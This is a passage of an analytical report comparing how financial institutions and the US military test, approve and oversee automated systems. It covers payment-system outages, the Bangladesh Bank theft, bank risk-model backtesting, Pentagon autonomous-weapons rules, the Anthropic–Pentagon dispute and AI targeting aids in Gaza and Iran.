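A limit may also protect one market and leave another exposed. During the flash crash, the five-second pause helped the E-mini but did not apply to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" across markets (Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*), and American regulators later introduced halts for individual shares. But halts stop people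 from selling when they most want to, and traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins.

Damage limits work well for trading partly because a computer can count money and stop at almost any amount. Weapons do harm in much larger units, so a Patriot battery limited to one missile could still have shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. Financial losses are also easier to reverse or compensate than the harm from a missile strike. After the flash crash, for example, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

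Stopping is also much safer in a market than in air defence, since stock exchanges close every night anyway. A battery that stops during an attack lets the missiles through. The Air Force's order sidelining Patriot in 2003 did no harm only because no such attack followed. An enemy can also exploit a limit on firing. If a battery may fire only ten missiles before it needs new permission, the enemy can send ten decoys first. Traders can try to provoke a halt too, but an exchange can expel them.

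Some damage limits do suit weapons. Perimeter's launch network, for example, stayed disconnected in peacetime. A damage limit is strongest when it works even if the machine it restrains is wrong. Knight's $2 million limit, had it been connected, would have stopped the router regardless of why it was sending orders. Patriot's restriction to missile targets was weaker because it relied on the computer's own classifications.

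## Central banks: payment systems, risk models and AI

When a trading firm buys shares, money has to move from its bank to the seller's bank. Large sums move through a computer system run by a central bank. Central banks have a stronger reputation for caution than trading firms, but they have delegated a good deal of authority to software. Their computers make huge payments final without anyone's approval, and bank supervisors, who often work for the central bank, let commercial banks use their own software to calculate how much capital they need.

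### How large payments settle

Commercial banks hold accounts at their central bank. In a real-time gross settlement system, a bank that owes another £10 million sends an instruction to the system, which checks that the paying bank has enough money and moves £10 million from its account to the other bank's. The payment is then final. "Gross" means the system settles each payment separately instead of adding up the day's payments and settling the difference. This prevents banks from building up large unpaid debts to each other during the day.

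According to Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), the Bank of England's system settled about 144,000 payments a day, worth £252 billion, through CHAPS, the British scheme for large payments. The Bank delegated an enormous volume of payments to the computer but left it little to decide, because the paying bank had already chosen the amount and the recipient, and the right result followed from arithmetic. A settlement system therefore needs to be reliable but hardly ever needs judgement, which makes it much easier to test than a missile defence system.

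### A routine change at the Bank of England

On Monday 20 October 2014 the Bank of England's payment system stopped for about nine hours. Over the weekend, staff had moved one bank's CHAPS membership to its subsidiary by adding one member to the system and deleting another. They considered this routine, but nobody had deleted a member since 2008, and programmers had since added two large functions. One matched payments that offset each other, so that banks needed less money on hand, and the other prepared the system to work with an emergency backup called MIRS. This work, including the preparation for the backup, had introduced three hidden faults. The deletion triggered one of them, which triggered the other two and stopped the system.

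Staff had tested the change on Saturday. Before opening on Monday, they also had every bank send £1 to the new member and receive £1 from it. These payments confirmed that the new member could pay and be paid, but did not test whether the other banks could still pay one another. Staff detected an error at 6:02, two minutes after the system opened.

Deloitte found several reasons why the tests had missed the faults:

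- The small group that wrote the software also tested it.
- The Bank had no full copy of the live system on which to rehearse a change.
- A complete check of the existing functions took up to eight weeks of one person's work, so staff ran only the parts they thought relevant.
- Most tests checked that a new function worked, and did not try bad data to see how the system would fail.

The Bank would have examined the deletion more closely if it had classed the change as significant, but it judged significance largely by size and cost. Boeing's mild rating for MCAS similarly reduced scrutiny. The board in charge of the Bank's system consisted mainly of the people who ran it, and Deloitte thought this was probably because the system had so rarely failed. It had been available 100% of the time in each of the previous five years. By the 3/n rule, five years without an outage support only the claim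 that outages happen less than once every 20 months, and the software had changed a good deal in that time.

The backup could have taken over within two and a half hours, but the Bank didn't use it. Staff had practised switching back from it at weekends and feared making mistakes if they had to do so overnight during the week. The main system had also restarted itself unexpectedly, so they did not know which payments had gone through and had to reconcile the accounts before repairing anything. The Bank stayed open until 20:00 and settled all 142,759 of the day's payments, worth £289 billion.

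The delay mostly hurt people buying houses. In a Law Society survey with 157 responses, 30% said the purchase did not go through until the next day or later. By March 2015 the Bank of England had paid £4,056.89 in compensation. It accepted all of Deloitte's recommendations (Bank of England, 2015).

### Outages in the euro system

The European Central Bank (ECB) and four national central banks run the euro area's equivalent, called TARGET2 until 2023 and now T2. The system had five major incidents in 2020. In the worst, on 23 October, a software fault in a network device stopped it for almost ten hours, according to the ECB (2020).

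BTW Media's summary of the independent review that followed reports that engineers had changed a setting on eight devices, and the change worked on six. On the other two, it disrupted a network that two sites in the same region shared, so the nearby backup site did not help. Operators took almost six hours to decide to move to another region, although international standards call for recovery within two hours. Engineers had no test environment for network changes, so important changes could go straight into the live system. The ECB (2021) acknowledged that the review had also found weaknesses in how operators tested the switch to a backup, and promised to carry out the review's 18 recommendations.

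By February 2025 the ECB had overhauled its T2 payment system and its crisis procedures. On 27 February, a storage component failed, and so did the mechanism that should have replaced it. The European markets regulator's statement *On the treatment of settlement fails* (ESMA, 2025) says a linked securities system began to fail at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15.

Staff first blamed the database. Moving to the backup site would have copied a database error there, so they kept the system offline while they searched through transactions. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that they found the faulty hardware only in the afternoon, and settlement resumed at 6 p.m. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received welfare payments late. The next day was payday for many public workers and pensioners, so a longer outage could have affected millions.

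The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* says the equipment's supplier had never seen the two parts fail together, and describes 20 follow-up actions. It also reports that T2 was available 99.8% of the time that year, above its target of 99.7%. T2's availability is measured for a little over 16 hours a day, about 255 days a year, so the target allows roughly 12 hours of outage a year, or most of one working day.

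Two more outages followed on 29 June and 6 July 2026, the second lasting about 40 minutes. *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week* (Canepa and Khushi, 2026) reports that a software update caused both.

Central banks seem to check ordinary payments much better than they check recovery from failures. Operators soon notice a fault in ordinary payments, because the system handles hundreds of thousands of them a day. They rarely need to recover from a failure, and practising on the live system could cause an outage. The ECB has begun to accept some of that risk. *Operational matters*, an ECB presentation (Körner, 2026), lists a requirement that the most important participants test their backup connections in live operation every six months.

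In both 2014 and 2025, staff left the system off while they doubted its records, although a backup was available. This was slow but defensible, because a late payment does less harm than a wrong one that is already final. The economist Aaron Klein told Reuters that a payment system that never fails may cost more than a few hours of delay.

### Authentic messages from thieves

A settlement computer processes instructions on the assumption that the sender has the right to send them. In February 2016 thieves exploited this at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds dollar accounts for about 250 central banks and other official institutions. They had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and obtained an operator's login for SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. On 4 February they ordered 35 payments, totalling $951 million, from the Bangladeshi bank's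 account at the New York Fed.

According to the Reuters journalists Das and Spicer, the New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they didn't name the intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again, and this time five went through automatically, for a total of $101 million. The Fed's software stopped the other 30 for a sanctions check because a Philippine bank's address contained the word Jupiter, which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. Staff noticed that the orders looked suspicious only after the software had stopped them, and one source called it a "total fluke". Four of the five payments that had already gone through also contained the word Jupiter.

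The Fed would have done better with a simple rule of holding every payment to an individual until someone in Dhaka confirmed it by telephone. That would have stopped the four payments, worth $81 million, that reached the thieves. It would not have delayed any of the 285 payment orders Bangladesh Bank had sent in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, because none was to an individual. The fifth payment, $20 million to a foundation in Sri Lanka, came back because the thieves had misspelled "foundation".

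The Fed looked for unusual patterns, but usually a day after the orders arrived. Bangladesh Bank didn't answer the Fed's questions because it was the weekend in Dhaka and the thieves had disabled the printer for incoming messages. When the bank's staff discovered the theft, they emailed an address that the Fed monitored only on weekdays. The Fed took four days to tell them that it had alerted the other banks.

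The New York Fed insisted that it had followed its procedures. In Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016), it described the payment instructions as "fully authenticated". The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes a letter in which the Fed explained that its further checks were meant to keep it from breaking sanctions and were "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer". This is a fair account of who was responsible for what, but it leaves a large gap, because authentication confirmed only that the orders had come through Bangladesh Bank's connection and nobody checked whether the bank had intended to pay.

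Fed officials had worried about an attack like this, but they took some comfort in knowing that nobody had ever cracked SWIFT's security software, according to Reuters' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*. The thieves didn't need to crack it, because they used a real login.

After the theft, the Fed began telephoning Bangladesh Bank to confirm each order. By August, it wanted to stop because the calls delayed genuine payments (Fortune, 2016). The Business Standard's *Reserve heist takes BB back to manual foreign payment* describes a similar procedure still in use years later, with an email and a phone call for each payment. A person can properly check two orders a day, but nobody could check London's 144,000 daily payments this way.

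### Banks that calculate their own capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors require more of it for riskier assets. In a simplified version of the rules, a bank multiplies each asset's value by a risk weight and holds capital worth 8% of the result. If €1 billion of mortgages has a weight of 35%, the bank needs €28 million. If the bank's own model (an "internal model") gives a weight of 10%, the bank needs only €8 million.

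Knight Capital lost money as soon as its router went wrong, but a bank can profit for years from a model that underestimates risk, because it can lend more with the same capital. Supervisors therefore don't rely on the bank's self-interest. In the euro area, approval works roughly as follows:

1. The bank builds the model, and a separate team in the bank validates it against past data.
2. The bank applies for permission. Supervisors examine the model, its data and the bank's controls, often on site.
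3. The supervisor refuses, approves the model, or approves it with conditions such as extra capital.
4. The bank monitors the model, and must get permission again before changing it in any important way.

The ECB (2026) has a long guide to these models, with chapters on validation, internal audit, use and changes. It sets a real check before models are given authority, and the chapter on changes directly addresses the problem at Boeing and the Army, where systems' authority grew beyond what anyone had verified.

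### What 250 days can show

Once a model of trading losses is in use, supervisors keep checking it with a backtest, which compares its forecasts with what happened. The method dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the bank loses more than that, supervisors count an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

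Even a sound model will sometimes have more by bad luck. If the chance of an exception is p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The rules set alarms at five and ten exceptions, which divide the results into green, amber and red zones. The formula gives these chances of landing in each:

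| Share of days the forecast really covers | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, a sound model | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's copy of the Basel text, gives the same 10.8% chance that a sound model will have at least five exceptions. The 44% chance that a model with 98% coverage will stay in the green zone is more worrying, because losses exceed such a model's forecast twice as often as they should.

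Changing the alarm threshold doesn't solve this. An alarm at four exceptions would miss the 98% model only 26% of the time, but would wrongly flag a sound model 24% of the time. Four years of results and an alarm at 15 exceptions would reduce each error rate to about 10% or less. But the supervisor would have to wait four years, and by then the bank might hold quite different assets.

The Basel rules handle this uncertainty sensibly by making the penalty fit the strength of the evidence, so a supervisor doesn't have to decide on weak evidence whether to ban a model. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel committee, the rules multiply the bank's modelled losses by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 at five exceptions and by 2 in the red zone. Five exceptions therefore raise the requirement by about 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

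The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* explains that supervisors can also withdraw permission from a single trading desk. They must do so if the desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year. This standard is very lenient, since a desk whose model covers only 97% of days would still pass 96% of the time, according to the error table that SAMA reproduces.

The backtest also counts a loss one euro above the forecast the same as one a billion euros above it. The assumption that days are independent is weakest in a crisis, when bad days come together. In 2007 and 2008, several large banks had far more exceptions than a sound model could plausibly produce, though the same models had looked fine for years.

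### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

A bank's own reviewers can also fail to stop a bad model. In January 2012, a London trading unit of JPMorgan held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default, and was exceeding its risk limits. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate of the unit's daily risk and brought the unit back within its limits.

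The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found an error in one formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change and made the market look calmer than it was.

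JPMorgan had a group that reviewed models before traders could use them. It approved this one after only limited backtesting, while known problems with the manual process remained and the unit was pressing for a quick decision. A Senate investigation found that the bank had told its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), about the breached limits and the expected fall in the risk figure, and that the OCC had not followed up. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year. The faulty model removed a warning, but it did not cause the whole loss, because traders and managers were taking large risks anyway.

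### The ECB reopens approved models

Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB reviewed risk models that banks in the euro area were already using. National supervisors had approved most of them before the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in 2014. The ECB carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation. As a result, the risk-weighted assets measured by the models rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. With a capital requirement of 8%, that increase would require about €22 billion more capital.

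Some of the 12% increase probably reflects weak models or lenient national approvals that had let banks understate their risks. But the ECB was also replacing different national practices with one standard, so a model could have met its original supervisor's rules and still fallen short of the new ones. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models if they corrected the faults.

The ECB re-examined systems that had already been approved, looked for faults without waiting for an accident, and made banks hold extra capital to cover the uncertainty while they made repairs. Few of the institutions in the earlier cases did anything comparable. The Army, for example, never reopened its decision about Patriot's automatic mode in this way. The ECB could do it partly because systems can keep running when a capital requirement rises by 12%.

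Supervisors have since limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. Under rules the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, the total can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Countries are still phasing this in. The standard formula is crude, but a bank can't lower this minimum by adjusting its own model.

### AI and the new American guidance

Central banks have mostly given AI work that a person can check before anyone acts on it. They use it to estimate current economic growth, sort documents and find errors in the data that banks report. In 2025 the Bank of England and the BIS tested AI that looks for criminal patterns across a whole payment network, a capability similar to one the New York Fed lacked in 2016. It helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, but the payments were simulated, so the result depends on how well the simulation imitated real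 criminals. Researchers at the BIS and the Bank of Canada also had a language model manage a bank's cash in a simulated payment system. The model did well, but it only made recommendations.

Central banks have kept interest-rate decisions for committees of people, and they were refusing to automate them long before modern AI. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule that sets the rate from inflation and from the gap between the economy's output and its potential:

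rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

If inflation is 1% and output is 6% below potential, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of −0.5%. A computer could apply the rule instantly. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve publish a rule of this kind and explain any departure from it. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed, opposed even this requirement, and had told Congress the year before that committing to a mathematical rule would be a grave mistake. Economists can run such a rule on past data, but the next crisis may not resemble the past, and they often revise their estimates of how far output is from potential. Refusing to commit to a rule also protects the Fed's power, so caution is probably not its only motive.

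Commercial banks have moved faster, and American supervisors recently changed their guidance on the banks' models. The main guidance had been SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, less than a year before JPMorgan's spreadsheet went into use. In it, the agencies told banks to have people who had not built a model challenge it, to check its logic and results, and to keep monitoring it. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among the withdrawn documents, along with a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

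The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based, meaning banks should put more effort into checking the models that could do the most harm. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance will probably matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, as FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* points out, though SR 11-7 was also only guidance.

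The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it still covers other AI models. The agencies therefore rewrote their main guidance on checking models without covering the systems that banks have least experience of checking. There is a reasonable case for this exclusion. Backtesting works when a model makes the same kind of numerical forecast every day, which an agent that answers customers or writes code does not do. Banks also remain responsible for operating safely, whatever software they use.

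### Are central banks more careful than armies?

Central banks and supervisors come closer than the armed forces to the careful checking expected of cautious institutions. Supervisors require banks to get permission before using an internal model, ask for evidence again when the model changes, and have reopened old approvals. The Bank of England and the ECB let outsiders investigate their outages and published the results, with some technical details removed. Those reviews are why we know so much about the two central banks' weak tests.

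Much of the difference, though, comes from the work itself. A payment system does the same simple job every day, and most payments can wait until the evening if it stops, whereas a missile defence system may have to do its job for the first time during a war. Central banks did worse in conditions more like a military's, with rare emergencies or an intelligent enemy. Operators in London and Frankfurt were afraid to use their backups, and thieves got past the New York Fed by correcting the format of their messages.

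The optimistic argument also assumes that institutions check their systems because failures cost them money. Failures cost central banks very little: the compensation the Bank of England paid for its 2014 outage would not have covered the cost of one of its programmers for two months. Paul Harris, a lawyer whom Reuters interviewed after the ECB's 2025 outage, thought central banks were held far less accountable for system failures than commercial banks. Central banks overhauled their systems anyway, so reputation and a sense of public duty may matter more to them than the cost. These motives are weaker for a commercial bank choosing a risk model, so its supervisors have to press it to check.

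## Military AI: the review rules and how they are applied

In the United States, the Pentagon reviews its own weapons and has a special procedure for those that can choose their own targets. No outside body approves weapons in the way that a supervisor must approve a large euro-area bank's use of its own risk model. The latest published version of the Pentagon's procedure seems to be the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no replacement seems to have been published by early December.

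### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. Patriot is therefore semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode and autonomous in its automatic mode. Telling a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as selecting a target, because the operator has to pick out particular tanks or a particular group of them.

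The rules would probably apply to five imaginary systems like this:

| System | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that homes in on a tank its operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A gun that fires by itself at drones attacking a base, while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, but defensive and supervised | Not needed |
| A transmitter that finds enemy radars and jams them | Autonomous, but without physical force | Not needed |
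| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Software that lists buildings for officers to bomb | Arguably not a weapon system | Directive may not apply |

The searching drone must be approved twice. Before full development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields it, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

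The exemption for supervised defences covers many weapons. War on the Rocks, a defence website, published an argument that the exemption is justified because such systems have protected bases and ships for decades and ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt this. A Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles fits the exemption, and Patriot had been in service for 19 years when its automatic mode led to the loss of the F/A-18. Many of the anti-drone weapons the Pentagon is now hurrying to buy would probably fit it too. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to shorten the approvals for those weapons as well.

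### What the Pentagon has to test

Every weapon under the directive has to go through rigorous testing, including the ones that don't need senior approval. The tests must be realistic and must allow for an enemy who adapts. Before fielding a weapon that does need approval, the three officials must also confirm, among other things, that:

- testers assessed it in realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the harm a mistaken attack could do;
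- trained operators can understand it and switch its functions on and off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- somebody will watch for changes in its use or surroundings that could make it fail.

If the officials refuse, the military can't field the weapon. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. On paper, these rules answer all four questions well.

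Whether a changed weapon is reviewed depends on somebody recognising that the change is substantial. The service that owns the weapon normally makes that judgement first, and a working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review only if the service asks. Boeing similarly judged its own changes to MCAS and decided that they added no serious risk.

The directive also sets no numerical limits. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work, and the risk of attacking the wrong target has to be acceptable, though not necessarily the lowest possible. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fires would have the lowest risk. American nuclear weapons, by contrast, have had to meet numerical limits since 1968.

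Suppose the officials decided to allow a searching drone to mistake a civilian lorry for a tank at most once in 1,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to show it 3,000 lorries without a mistake. If engineers then retrained its software on new images, the old result would no longer prove much about the new version. With monthly updates, testers would have to show it about 100 lorries a day. Simulation could supply most of them, as far as the testers trusted the simulator.

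### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", an omission the Harvard Human Rights Clinic criticizes. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target might exercise enough judgment without seeing the targets.

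The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the Pentagon's policy. The wording is flexible because a person who had to approve every shot couldn't defend a ship against 40 missiles at once. But this flexibility also means that an official must decide what the rule requires before finding that a design breaches it.

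### Who can waive what

In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver can remove both senior approvals and the list of things the officials would have had to confirm. The service must still test the weapon and meet the requirement about human judgement, but the officials who could have refused the weapon no longer have to see the test results. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

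Outsiders can't tell how well the two gates work. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that either no programme had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did, and that it was still unclear whether any weapon had been reviewed. If nobody had tried to build a weapon that required review, that would support the view that militaries are cautious about autonomy, but it would also mean that the procedure had never been needed to stop one.

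### Software outside the rules

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, or systems that "are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for AI. A language model that summarises intelligence or a program that ranks possible targets doesn't fire anything, so the military can treat it as ordinary software. If an officer then approves each target, any weapon that carries out the attack may be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review, even though the software may have determined which people or buildings the officer considered.

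CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. The argument against this is that staff officers have always used maps, databases and lists, and a senior review of every spreadsheet would be absurd. A better dividing line might be whether users have time to check the software's output against another source. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the current definitions instead of replacing them.

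### Fewer testers and more haste

The Pentagon's test office does much of the work that the directive requires. It approves test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list, and it decides which changes to a weapon require new tests. Hegseth cut its staff by more than half in 2025, citing an internal review that had found duplicated and inessential work. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office then dropped more than a third of the programmes on its list. Those programmes still had to be tested, but the service that wanted each weapon now judged its own tests.

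The department's January 2026 AI strategy aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The 30-day target covers general-purpose models, not the software that guides weapons, but a month is very little time to learn how a new model behaves in military work. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were already setting deadlines for a command Hegseth had proposed two months before.

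The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains Trump's order to update the directive. It criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and states that America's competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. It defines a robust system as one that keeps performing "outside intended operating conditions", which is closer to trustworthiness than to plain reliability. The order could therefore weaken or strengthen the directive.

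GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), an audit for Congress, examined whether the Pentagon has the staff to carry out such instructions. It covered the "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to keep the Pentagon's AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. The office that coordinates the programme had filled three of its ten posts. The council meant to bring the services together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. Officials blamed other priorities. The Pentagon accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

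The audit is also relevant to Directive 3000.09, because officials reviewing a weapon that uses AI must confirm that the weapon is consistent with the 2022 Responsible AI plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made its AI more trustworthy.

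In 2023 GAO called for guidance on AI purchases across the whole Defense Department, and two years later part of it was still a draft in internal review. A later GAO audit found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without those lessons, an agency may buy again from a supplier that has already proved unreliable.

Empty posts and late plans show that the Pentagon increased its demand for AI much faster than its capacity to check it. They don't show that any particular weapon went untested, since the services do most of the testing themselves. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials have also acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

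### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy required AI companies to let the military put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It told the Pentagon in early 2026 that its models were not ready for use in such weapons.

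Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that leading AI models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the firm a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused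 to suspend a related one.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point about control. A commander shouldn't discover mid-operation that a company has switched off the software because it disapproves, and an elected government answers for the use of force in a way that a company doesn't. Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people largely saw the contract provision as a response to Anthropic.

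None of this addresses Amodei's claim about reliability. Neither side published test results for models used in autonomous weapons, so the public argument was about who should decide, with little discussion of what evidence the decision required. Anthropic had its own interests, since a reputation for safety helps it attract customers and staff. Still, its refusal was a check on deployment, and the new policy is designed to keep suppliers from providing one. The decision now depends on Directive 3000.09 and the officials who apply it.

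OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The agreement bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, this limit restricts the military less than Anthropic's terms would have. OpenAI said that its models would run only on remote servers, not on the weapons themselves, and that the contract held the Pentagon to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

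### Targeting aids in Gaza and Iran

Militaries already use AI to suggest targets for people to approve. The most detailed account of how a military checked such a system before using it concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

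According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

If this account is accurate, the army gathered evidence before it delegated, and the sample was large enough to estimate the system's accuracy. With 30 mistakes in 300 names, the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 93%. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 names contains about 3,700 people who don't belong on it. The army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and accepted that rate for decisions about whom to kill. The sample measured only whether the names were right, not whether the person was at home when the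 bomb fell or who else was in the building.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law. Both sides agree that a person looked at each target, but they disagree about whether this was a meaningful check, and only the army's own records could settle that. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has an obvious interest in its version being believed.

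A person with enough time can catch serious mistakes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 about people whose profiles in a targeting system were linked to a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The spreadsheet, which was the only evidence against them, was a list of about 1,000 students taking exams. The officer noticed the mistake, but someone with 20 seconds for each name might not have.

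American forces use Maven, a system that finds objects in images and video. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The Army knew about a weakness that tests without snow would have missed. In February 2024, US Central Command used such software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and its chief technology officer said that people checked every suggestion.

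By the 2026 war with Iran, Maven included a language model. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude, the model at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic, had helped propose hundreds of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data, and said that people always made the final decision on what to strike. The military has not published any tests of the model's accuracy or any figures on how often officers rejected its suggestions. Without the rejection rate, Cooper's assurance is not enough to rule out automation bias.

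### Nuclear command

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much they cover:

| Who | When | What the pledge covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United States and China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

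In December 2024, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined either statement.

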